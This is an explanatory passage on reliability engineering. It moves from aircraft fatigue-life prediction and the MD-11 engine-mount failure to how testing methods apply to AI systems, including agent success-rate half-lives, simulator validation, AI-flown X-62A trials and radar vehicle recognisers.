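If m is 4, a crack grows four times as fast when its length doubles. Under a constant load, the crack then takes longer to grow from 1 to 2 mm than from 2 to 20 mm. An inspector who can find cracks of 1 mm instead of 2 mm has more than twice as long to act before they reach 20 mm.

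According to Nicholas, the Air Force took the shortest time a crack could need to grow from the smallest size inspectors were sure to find to the size at which the part breaks, and set the time between inspections at a half or a third of that. If the growth took 6,000 flights, inspections would come every 3,000 or 2,000 flights. Inspectors who just missed a crack because it was too small would then have one or two more chances to find it before the part broke.

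This doesn't work for every kind of fatigue. Rapid, small vibrations can cause high-cycle fatigue, which may produce no visible damage until the part is close to breaking. Nicholas said there was not yet a reliable way to detect it in the field. The Air Force tried to keep vibration low enough that the part would never break, but had no guidance on what to do if vibration briefly exceeded that level.

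### Tracking each aircraft

A part's retirement age or inspection interval depends on a forecast of how the part will be used. Manufacturers traditionally assume one demanding pattern of use for the whole fleet. If they assume the peacetime spectrum in the table and the aircraft flies in combat, the forecast life is too long by a factor of 2.7. Assuming the combat spectrum for an aircraft that flies only in peacetime leads its owner to scrap parts that are still good.

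Flight recorders let engineers use the loads each aircraft has actually experienced instead of a forecast. The National Research Council's *System Design for Reliability* (2015) describes monitoring in service, usually with sensors, as the most accurate source of load histories. Engineers can then set different retirement dates for two aircraft of the same age.

Few aircraft measure the stress in each part directly, so engineers may have to infer it from data such as speed and control positions. Dekker trained machine-learning models to do this and checked them against more than 1,000 hours of data from three commercial helicopters fitted with strain gauges, which measure load directly. Tracking loads this way justified much longer lives for some parts than the standard assumptions did. But a simple version that ignored errors in the estimated loads was not always safe. A version that accounted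 for those errors when predicting a part's life was more dependable.

### The MD-11 engine mount

On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore away from the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

Two metal lugs with a steel bearing inside them hold the rear of the engine's mount to the wing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the bearing's outer ring had broken in two. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all the way round the edge of a groove inside the ring and covered about 75% of the broken surface, and the rest had failed from overstress.

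Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's designer, already knew that these rings could crack and had evidence that a broken ring could change the load on the lugs and damage them. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes how mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on one aircraft in 2007, after only 6,058 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight). Boeing concluded that the lug crack would hardly grow and that, if one lug failed, the other would hold.

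In 2014 Boeing used a calculated fatigue life to justify postponing the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 cycles to 29,260, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet* reported that the UPS cargo jet that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles. Under the old limit, the inspection would have been due about 1,100 cycles before the accident, though nobody can be sure it would have found the cracks.

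A broken bearing changes the load on a lug, so a fatigue calculation that is correct for a lug with a sound bearing may then give the wrong life. The second lug was also a poor backup because both lugs held the same bearing, so one fault could overload both.

After the accident, UPS found broken rings on three of its 26 MD-11s. Investigators also traced ten earlier bearing failures that operators had found in service. Operators had reported only two of them to both Boeing and the FAA, and one to neither. Responsibility is disputed. Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that UPS had not required detailed bearing inspections that Boeing recommended, and that UPS blamed Boeing's assurance that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft. In July 2026, the NTSB's final report was still months away.

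### Where Miner's rule goes wrong

Even with the right loads, the damage sum can be wrong because it ignores the order of the loads, which can affect how long metal lasts. Dias and colleagues compared Miner's rule with experiments in which researchers loaded specimens first at a high stress and then at a lower one until they broke. The rule predicted the remaining life of a nickel-silver alloy well, but failed for two kinds of steel.

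A "double linear" rule, which replaces Miner's single straight line with two, fitted the steels better. Suppose a part made of the plain carbon steel lasts half as long at the high stress as at the low one, and has used 43% of its high-stress life. It has 57% of its low-stress life left by Miner's rule, but only about 36% by the double linear rule with the average constants that Dias and colleagues estimated. They used the same two-stress experiments to estimate those constants and to check the rule, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for a new steel would be.

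Fatigue damage does not accumulate linearly. A load cycle that would barely affect a new part can considerably lengthen an existing crack, so high loads early in a part's life may make later low loads more harmful. Farid also notes that Miner's rule becomes much less accurate under random vibration across a wide range of frequencies.

Corrosion adds damage that doesn't depend on the number of load cycles. Salt can pit the metal of an aircraft parked beside the sea and give cracks a place to start. An S-N curve from clean specimens tested in dry air will then overestimate the metal's fatigue life. A stone or other foreign object can weaken a part in the same way between one flight and the next.

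Engineers can manage most of these errors by testing for load order, protecting against corrosion and inspecting for cracks. The errors are a good reason to treat a Miner sum of 1 as a rough guide and keep well below it.

### Physical causes or past failure rates

For electronic parts, military engineers long relied on a method that needs no theory of damage. A handbook called MIL-HDBK-217 lists average failure rates from past equipment. The engineer looks up the rate for a type of part and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as temperature and quality:

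λ = λ_G × π₁ × π₂ × …

A part with a base rate of 0.1 failures per million hours, a temperature factor of 3 and an environment factor of 4 has a predicted rate of 1.2 failures per million hours.

In 2015 the National Research Council judged this method's predictions inaccurate and "highly misleading", because they rest on field data without any understanding of why the parts failed. It warned that they could lead to bad designs and poor decisions about spares. It preferred "physics of failure", of which fatigue-life prediction is one example. In this approach, engineers identify each way a part can fail, work out the stress at the vulnerable spot and apply a damage model.

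Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to the same study, criticize the handbook for assuming a constant hazard rate, which is wrong for anything that wears out. In 1965 the handbook gave a single rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every integrated circuit built on one chip. When engineers later extended its model of a small memory chip to one with 16 times the capacity, they calculated an average of 13 seconds between failures. The last revision dates from 1995, before some common modern components existed.

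Peter and colleagues were not neutral, since their research centre at the University of Maryland had recommended a change of direction two decades earlier. They concede that physical models also have limits, because engineers find it hard to combine several kinds of stress in one model or to add up many competing ways of failing into a prediction for a whole system. The criticism of constant failure rates is still convincing, because it follows from what engineers know about wear.

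Records of past failures are still valuable. In the MD-11 case, the service record gave cause for concern even though the physical analysis was reassuring. A failure rate cannot explain why a bearing broke, but repeated failures can show engineers that their explanation is incomplete.

### What the method needs

To predict when a part will fail from fatigue, engineers need to know how it gets damaged, measure the load that damages it, and have a law that relates load to damage. For a metal bracket under repeated bending, the mechanism is crack growth, strain gauges measure the load, and S-N curves and Paris's law relate the two. Even when engineers know the mechanism and the law, their prediction is unreliable if the actual load differs from the one they assumed, as it did for the MD-11's lugs once the bearing broke.

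Engineers find the constants in the law by breaking test parts, which must fail by the same mechanism as parts in service. This matters most when engineers speed up a test by making it harsher. They can load a bracket more heavily, break it in an afternoon and use the S-N curve to work back to ordinary loads, as long as the bracket cracks in the same way at both levels. If they also heat it so much that it slowly stretches and tears instead, they won't learn how long a bracket will last in a cool wing, however many they break.

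## Which parts of fatigue-life prediction carry over to AI?

According to the National Academies workshop report, software has no counterpart to fatigue, or to burn-in, the practice of running new equipment for a while so that defective units fail before delivery. Once developers freeze a trained model, it is a file of fixed numbers, and running it ten million times does not change the file. The camera and computer around the model do wear out, but ordinary hardware methods cover those.

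Software reliability is still probabilistic because the inputs are random, as in Butler and Finelli's model of flight-control software. Xingyu Zhao (2026) concludes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability depends on the user as well as the program. Two military units with the same recogniser can have different failure rates, much as two aircraft of the same design can use up their fatigue lives at different speeds.

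### Ageing without wear

A frozen model can get worse at its job when the world no longer matches its training data, for example because an army has bought a new type of lorry or repainted the old ones. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, call this a form of "aging" and propose managing it with standard tools such as the average time between failures and the bathtub curve, which describes equipment that fails often when new, seldom in mid-life and often again as it wears out.

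The comparison with fatigue is a good reason to keep measuring a model's error after delivery, but a poor basis for forecasting it. Engineers can forecast the growth of a fatigue crack by counting load cycles, but a model's error doesn't track hours of use or calendar time. When the enemy introduces new vehicles, a recogniser in storage becomes outdated as quickly as one that flies every day. Its error can rise overnight if the enemy repaints its vehicles and, unlike a crack, may shrink again when the snow melts.

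### Adding up errors by condition

The load spectrum has a close counterpart in AI, the operational profile. Engineers use Miner's rule to add up the damage from each level of stress. Similarly, evaluators can multiply a model's error rate in each condition by that condition's share of the work, then add the results. The same weighted sum gives the model's overall accuracy.

Suppose a recogniser is wrong on 2% of objects by day and 10% at dusk, and its buyers expect it to do four-fifths of its work by day. In combat, the unit flies more at dusk and also encounters smoke, in which nobody tested the recogniser.

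| Condition | Error in tests | Expected share | Adds to error | Share in combat | Adds to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Dusk | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Smoke | Not tested | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| Total | | | 3.6% | | 5.6% to 25.6% |

Evaluators can account for the extra dusk flying by putting the new shares into the same sum. But the recogniser's error rate in smoke is unknown and could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5.6% to 25.6%. An engineer who lacks a fatigue test at one stress can often read the life off the S-N curve between two tested stresses, but evaluators have no such curve for estimating the error rate in smoke from the error rate at dusk.

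A few trials in smoke would narrow the range considerably. If the recogniser got all 29 of 29 independent smoke images right, its error in smoke would be at most 10% at 95% confidence, and the overall error at most 7.6%, taking the day and dusk figures as exact. But testers can run these trials only if they anticipate smoke. The sum is also valid only if "dusk" covers the same conditions in the test and in the war, and a 10% error rate measured over desert may not hold over forest.

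Engineers can use Miner's rule to estimate when a part will break, because damage accumulates. But a recogniser that has processed 10,000 images at dusk is no closer to failure than a new one, so the weighted sum gives only how often it will fail.

Re-weighting also lets evaluators use tests in which hard cases are deliberately overrepresented. If half of 1,000 test images show dusk, the recogniser above would make about 60 errors, or 6%, and the 80/20 weights would bring this back to 3.6%. Xingyu Zhao recommends this kind of correction for tests designed to provoke failures. The correction works only when testers know how much more common each case was in the test than it will be in use.

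Simple shares are not enough when the order of events matters, as it does for an autonomous vehicle. At the National Academies workshop, Jesse Poore described one solution. Testers map the states a user can put the software in, attach a probability to each move between states, and generate tests as random paths through the map. The same map works for novices and experts, with different probabilities for each. An army could use the same map for patrol and for an assault, provided it could estimate the probabilities for an assault.

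*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighting to language models. It divides a model's work into fields such as law and coding, divides coding into languages such as Python and C++, and weights the failure rate in each category by how often the user needs that kind of work. The method starts from a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, so it gives bounds on reliability, which suits an assessor with little prior evidence. It requires every task to start in a fresh session. It does not cover a model that remembers earlier tasks or uses tools along the way, because one mistake can then affect the next task.

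### The SMART framework

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) tried to apply reliability statistics as a whole to AI in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Their SMART framework covers a system's structure, the metrics to use, analysis of why it fails, its reliability, and test planning. They start by choosing a suitable measure of time, such as the number of times a system calls an algorithm or the number of miles a self-driving car travels.

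They then split each failure into two steps. Something disruptive happens, such as the arrival of an unfamiliar object or noisy data, and the system either copes or fails. If events of type j arrive at a rate λⱼ and each has a probability pⱼ of causing a failure, the overall failure rate is

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ.

A hypothetical drone meets two dust clouds an hour and mishandles 5% of them. It also loses part of its image once every ten hours and mishandles half of those cases. It would fail 0.15 times an hour, or about once every seven hours.

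This separates the harshness of the surroundings from the weakness of the system, as fatigue engineers separate load from strength. But engineers have to list the types of event, and a type they leave out adds nothing to the calculated rate, however dangerous it is.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the statistics with records of how often human drivers took over from self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Adjusted for mileage, the takeover rate fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but stayed flat at Zoox. The falling rates are evidence that three companies improved their cars, but not a forecast of how a frozen model would perform in a new city. Hong and colleagues also question the usual assumption that software approaches perfect reliability as testing continues, because an AI algorithm may have errors that developers cannot remove. They point to a model from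 1990 that adds a constant failure rate to one that falls with testing.

### Stress tests

When engineers speed up a fatigue test by raising the load, they use the S-N curve to calculate how much time they save. If the curve's exponent b is −0.1, a load 50% above normal uses up a part's life about 58 times as fast, so one hour of testing represents about 58 hours of service.

Hong and colleagues consider which forms of accelerated testing would work for AI. Testers can run an algorithm more often than its users would, but they can't speed up its ageing, because software does not usually age. They can also make the inputs harder by adding noise, choosing scenes unlike the training data, or showing identical twins to a face recogniser. Testers would still need an acceleration factor that links the stress test to normal use to turn the results into a prediction.

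No general law gives that factor for a trained model. Suppose heavy noise raises a recogniser's error from 2% to 40%. Nobody can tell from that result how many hours of ordinary flying the test represents, or whether ordinary flying would ever cause the same mistakes. The errors may have a different cause, just as the overheated bracket stretches instead of cracking. Stress tests of AI are good at finding weaknesses, but a short stress test can't stand in for a long period of ordinary use.

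Counting weaknesses doesn't show how often a system will fail either. In Xingyu Zhao's illustration, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years lowers it by 0.2. Siddhartha Dalal showed the National Academies workshop an efficient way to search for faults. For 13 settings with three values each, 15 tests out of nearly 1.6 million possible combinations can include every pair of values. Such a set finds many faults in ordinary software, because most of them involve only two or three settings, but it also isn't designed to measure how often users will encounter the faults it misses.

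If a model's errors changed smoothly with conditions, testers could learn about ordinary use from nearby conditions, even without an acceleration factor. Fatigue life is very sensitive to stress, but engineers can calculate the effect. In an example from Hong and colleagues, adding a little noise to a picture of a horse makes a recogniser label it a deer. Someone chose that noise to cause the mistake, but even without an attacker, rewording a request to a language model can change its behaviour when the task stays the same. Small changes to a program can also alter its reliability dramatically, according to the National Academies report, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

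Jim Streilein told the workshop that most hardware components also have no physical model from which engineers could estimate reliability. Testers have to count those components' failures under realistic conditions too, but brackets and bearings at least vary from one unit to another.

Every copy of a frozen recogniser contains the same numbers, so a test result for one copy holds for the rest and needs no scatter factor for differences between them. This reduces the amount of testing needed. But if 100 drones carry the same recogniser and a certain paint pattern hides a launcher from one of them, it will hide the launcher from any other with the same view. The whole fleet can therefore start to fail on the same day, whereas the first break among a set of brackets gives the owner time to inspect the others.

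### Do AI agents have a half-life?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps and can use software tools. A longer task gives it more chances to fail, so survival statistics seem suited to modelling its failures.

The main data come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimates how long people take to do tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and how often AI agents complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. As METR (2026) points out, this is not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

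Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord explained this by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them fails the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% success rate at a task length of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes, and the measured length was 15 minutes.

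If this were a law, a tester could measure an agent on short tasks and calculate its reliability on long ones. Ord left open whether the pattern held for other kinds of task. It also fitted people badly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, from which the pattern implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

Later analysis went against the constant rate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula predicts a ratio of about three. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis based on the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k:

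S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

With k equal to 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The change matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two formulas give these results:

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
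| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 91 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

Even the second column is uncertain. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Kwa and colleagues could not measure horizons confidently even at 95%. A commander who wants an agent to be right 99 times in 100 needs an estimate from the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

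The hazard may appear to fall only because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each type has a constant hazard, and the average success rate on one-hour tasks is 67%. A single constant hazard would then give 20% on four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 28%, because most successes on four-hour tasks are on the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Differences in difficulty also affect the headline figures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty in its model, and the resulting 80% horizons differ from METR's by about a factor of ten.

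*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task. A curve that seems to show a falling hazard is equally compatible with a constant or rising one in every task. Running each task several times gives more information, because it shows whether agents keep failing the same tasks. In Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs, none of the main estimates clearly supported a falling hazard, and most of those for the strongest models pointed to a rising one. The evidence for a rising hazard was much weaker when the analysis included only tasks for which METR had timed people directly.

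These estimates also depend on the first steps of a long task being as hard as the same steps in a short task. Ruiqi Zhao tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Each of the 100 chains came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and 573 of 800 on the long one. Most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the long version's request. A second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, showed a gap twice as large.

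A bracket does not behave this way, because its first 24 load cycles do the same damage whether the engineer plans to stop at 24 or at 48. The tests used arithmetic puzzles rather than agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents in a headquarters. The results still show that testers cannot assume a long task is a short one continued.

How quickly performance declines also depends on the type of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared nine models on tasks of increasing length and found that success fell fastest on a cipher task, in which one wrong edit spoils every later step. Passing at the usual test length gave almost no information about performance twenty steps later. Survival curves are useful for describing such results, but planners cannot apply an agent's half-life on software tasks to a targeting task.

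### Machine learning that predicts fatigue

Engineers have also used machine learning to predict fatigue itself, and such a system is much easier to certify than a target recogniser. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft. The first stage predicts the stress at each place from 12 flight parameters that describe a mission, such as speed, altitude and fuel weight. The second predicts the damage per flight, and the last uses Miner's rule to convert that damage into a number of flights.

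The researchers had data on seven missions. For each place on the wing, they trained the models on five missions, adjusted them on another and tested them on the remaining one. A random split could have put nearly identical cases in both the training and the test data, which would have made the models look more accurate than they were. For lives between 1,000 and a million flights, the average error was 4%. Errors were much larger for some places with longer lives, but those places were in little danger of cracking.

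Ladrón and colleagues then used the sixth mission to set a margin of 13.5% around each prediction, meant to cover 95% of cases. It covered 95.2% of the test cases in that range. They also found that eight test cases lay unusually far from the training data, with an average error of about 10%.

This validation has two limits. It split the missions into training and test sets separately for each place on the wing, so a test mission for one place could be a training mission for another, and the test did not involve a mission new to the whole system. The "true" lives came from conventional simulations and Miner's rule rather than from cracks in real wings. The test therefore shows that the system reproduces the engineers' calculation, including any errors in it.

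Engineers can still deal with those limits because each input is a physical quantity with a known range, so they can check whether a new mission lies within the data. When the stress predictions were slightly worse for one mission, Ladrón and colleagues could see that its altitudes and weights were poorly represented in the training data. But even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and checking that each pixel is within its normal range would not reveal an unfamiliar vehicle.

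Known physics also gives engineers correct answers to check predictions against and a way to allow for errors. If the system predicts a life of 20,000 flights, the 13.5% margin puts the conventional figure between 17,300 and 22,700. An engineer who applies a scatter factor of 2.5 would retire the part after 8,000 flights, less than half of the lower figure. If a prediction looks odd, the engineer can run the slower simulation before the aircraft flies. No calculation from physics can establish whether an object in an image is a launcher, and a scatter factor cannot be applied to a recogniser's answer.

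## How well do test ranges and simulators predict performance in the field?

No law like the S-N curve links a trained model's errors in one condition to its errors in another, so testers try to reproduce field conditions on a range or in a simulator. Experience with ordinary weapons shows that results can change a lot when tests become more realistic.

### Why systems fail more often in operational tests

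Much developmental testing is done on single components, by operators who usually know the system thoroughly. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the complete system and mostly decide for themselves what to do with it. Parts that worked separately may interfere with each other, and the soldiers make mistakes that an engineer would not. The developmental tests may also have used a prototype that differs from the production model.

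At the National Academies workshop, Ernest Seglie cited data given to the Defense Science Board in 2000. In operational tests, 80% of Army systems had failed to reach half their required mean time between failures.

Later official figures cover more than reliability. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether a system is "suitable", which also depends on matters such as maintenance. According to DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010), only about 75% of systems had passed over 25 years, and the overall situation was not improving. Four of eight programmes failed in 2007 and two of six in 2008. According to FlightGlobal, DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025 found that a new airborne jammer performed at least as well as the old one against the threats on the range, but was unsuitable, mainly because of poor reliability.

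Operational tests can also be too easy or too short. DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary* lists 252 judgements on whether testing was adequate, including 61 of "partially adequate" and 24 of "not adequate". The reasons included collecting too little data and not testing against all the relevant threats.

Larry Crow asked the workshop how much of the extra failure rate in operational tests came from new kinds of failure, and how much from known kinds happening more often. Jim Streilein replied that his agency had an idea of the overall ratio for some systems, but that its analyses of possible failures never fully accounted for the environment in which the systems would be used. The question matters to anyone who wants to combine operational test results with results from the tests that had lower failure rates.

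### Combining the two kinds of test

Operational trials are expensive and therefore few, so testers are tempted to supplement them with developmental results. Duane Steffey showed the workshop one way to do this. In his method, λ is the ratio of the mean time to failure in operational tests to that in developmental tests, and is normally below 1.

Steffey used 30 fictitious failure times, with a mean of 19.53 hours in the developmental test and 16.09 hours in the operational one. He assumed that λ was 0.75 and chose the weights that would give the smallest squared error on average:

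0.40 × 19.53 + 0.43 × 16.09 = 14.73 hours.

The combined estimate is lower than both means for two reasons. First, if λ is 0.75, a mean of 19.53 hours in the developmental test corresponds to only 14.65 hours in operational use, so the developmental data pull the estimate down. Second, the weight of 0.40 on 19.53 is the same as a weight of 0.53 on 14.65, and adding the other weight of 0.43 gives a total of 0.96 instead of 1, which lowers the estimate further.

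Steffey proved that if λ is known, the combined estimate has a smaller average error than one from the operational data alone. If λ is uncertain, combining still helps as long as the analyst's best guess is about right, but it can make the estimate less accurate if the guess is far off. The same 19.5 hours of developmental data would count as 9.8 operational hours if λ were 0.5, and as the full 19.5 if λ were 1.

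The Army figures suggest that 0.75 is too high. Seglie assumed that managers would not send a system to its operational test unless they were fairly sure it would meet its reliability requirement. If the Army's systems did meet their requirements in developmental tests, λ was below 0.5 for four out of five of them.

Seglie thought experts could probably guess λ, but he still had reservations about pooling because the two environments are very different and produce very different failures. A combined average also draws attention away from what went wrong and how to fix it. He preferred to find out why λ differs from 1 and then add the missing stresses to developmental tests, so that engineers could improve the design earlier.

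Francisco Samaniego replied that Bayesian estimates work well even when the initial guess, or prior, is poor, provided that analysts do not overstate their confidence in it. Analysts can also try several plausible priors and see how much the answer changes, and they can still investigate the failures after pooling the data. Samaniego also had a less demanding method, which assumes only that a system is more likely than not to fail sooner in the operational test. He said this assumption had proved true in many applications.

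His reply handles uncertainty about λ better than it handles new kinds of failure. Pooling makes sense for a radio that fails in the same ways in both tests, only sooner when soldiers use it. It is harder to defend for a recogniser that is exposed to snow only in the operational test. The analyst would then have to allow for such a wide range of λ that the developmental data would get very little weight and hardly be worth including.

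US policy is nevertheless moving towards combining evidence from different stages of testing and use. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out plans to use data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use in the field, and to reduce or eliminate the divisions between the phases. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues support integration in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), but point out that different organisations run these tests, with different aims and degrees of realism. Fred Myers had told the workshop that testers should plan any pooling of data in advance and check that the prototype represents the production system. With machine learning, they would have to repeat that check after every retraining.

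### What a simulator has to get right

DOT&E considers live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible", so simulators have to supply part of the evidence. According to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*, testers completed the last 42% of the F-35 fighter's required mission trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, which can present newer and more numerous threats than an open-air range can.

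A simulator has to copy everything that affects the system's behaviour, but it can leave out the rest. For software that recognises objects, that includes sensor noise, shadows and the texture of the ground. For software that flies an aircraft, it includes how the aircraft responds to its controls and how often new data arrive.

The mismatches between simulation and real flight can be small. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor drone whose controller learned in simulation, by trial and error, to fly into another aircraft. The controller received data 40 to 50 times a second in training, but only 10 to 20 times a second in early flight tests. The simulation also stopped when the drone reached its target. In real flight, the drone passed through the target's position and then sometimes manoeuvred violently to get the target back in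 view.

When real interceptions failed, the drone had trouble keeping the moving aircraft in its camera's view, and the researchers could not at first tell whether the controller or the vision system was at fault. They replaced the aircraft with a virtual target and fed its position to the controller. The drone then flew much as it had in simulation. This is good evidence that the controller works outside the simulator, but not that the drone can find a real aircraft.

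To validate a simulator, testers run the same cases in it and in the physical world, then compare the results. An authority can then accredit the simulator, which means accepting it for a stated use. DOT&E wants both steps to continue throughout a system's life.

A simulator can run millions of trials, but the number of physical trials limits what those runs can prove. Suppose testers fly 20 missions, drawn at random from the planned uses, and the simulator correctly predicts whether each will succeed. By the zero-failure formula, the simulator could still be wrong about nearly 14% of such missions, at 95% confidence. If the system then fails in 0.1% of a million simulated missions, the testers have a very precise estimate of its failure rate in the simulator, but its real failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

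Even that limit applies only to the conditions of the 20 missions. If the testers flew all of them in clear air, two simulators with different models of dust could both match every flight but predict different results in a dust cloud.

*Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), argued that testers cannot infer how a system will behave in untested scenarios if they do not know how it makes decisions. It also argued that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. For these, it recommended fielding the least risky function first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with its riskier functions.

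### From simulator to cockpit

The X-62A, the experimental F-16 that carried Frank Kendall in 2024, provides the best-documented case of AI moving from a simulator to a fighter aircraft. In DARPA's dogfighting programme, teams tested their software in simulation, then with real flight hardware connected to a simulation, and then in the air. After the first AI flights in December 2022, the programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, 2023). The software's opponents and weapons were still simulated on those flights.

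Later flights pitted the aircraft against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights therefore tested successive versions of the software, and their combined results would not give a success rate for the last one. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the AI won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely.

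A newer project, Have Remy, examined the step from simulator to aircraft more directly. In 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force's test pilot school trained dozens of AI agents to evade missiles in simple simulations. They varied the conditions at random, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had practised on. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them flew the X-62A on about six flights that autumn.

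| Part of the trial | In simulation | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Simulated, with random variations | Real |
| Incoming missile | Simulated | Simulated |
| Crew | Students watched from a simulator cockpit in the last stage | Two people, who took over after each run |

Participants told Aerospace America that the agents had mostly flown as expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling. The surprises included a left turn that one agent made by banking right and pushing, which left the crew floating out of their seats. All three participants who spoke to the magazine said the method had worked.

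That conclusion seems fair for the flying. But the missile was simulated in the air as well as on the ground, so the flights could not reveal errors in the missile model. The participants also were not trying to measure how many missiles the agents evaded, and in some scenarios evasion was impossible. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, lists other things that the X-62A's AI flights had left out by then, including real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents.

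Lockheed Martin also used data from the flights to correct its software and simulations. The company says its engineers could write and test an update within hours (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026), which is an advantage during development.

### Image recognisers in new places

Researchers have published much better numbers for image recognition. The losses below occurred without any enemy trying to cause them.

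For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle-recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and scores are now about 99%. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the rest. The network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could often identify a vehicle from the surrounding ground because the training and test images shared the same backgrounds.

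Shaya then used a larger dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of surroundings. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from three cluttered ones. Removing the background raised the score on the cluttered scenes to 30.8%, so the background caused only a small part of the drop. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8%.

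Changes in viewing angle also reduced performance. Shaya trained networks on images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them on images taken from others, keeping the amount of training data constant.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. Training at angles on both sides of an untrained one hardly helped, so interpolation did little to fill the gaps, unlike with the S-N curve. At 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, and one trained at 30° and 60° scored 71.3%.

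Adding training images from a new angle for most vehicle types can make a network worse at recognising the types left out. When no vehicle type had training images within 45° of the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had images at the test angle, accuracy on the few without them fell to 9.0%, because the network usually mistook them for one of the types that had them. An army that quickly collects images of common enemy vehicles from a new angle could therefore become worse at recognising rare ones. These results come from civilian vehicles and modest amounts of data, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a military system. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), written by the dataset's creators, reports finding no good method for dealing with the changes of scene and angle.

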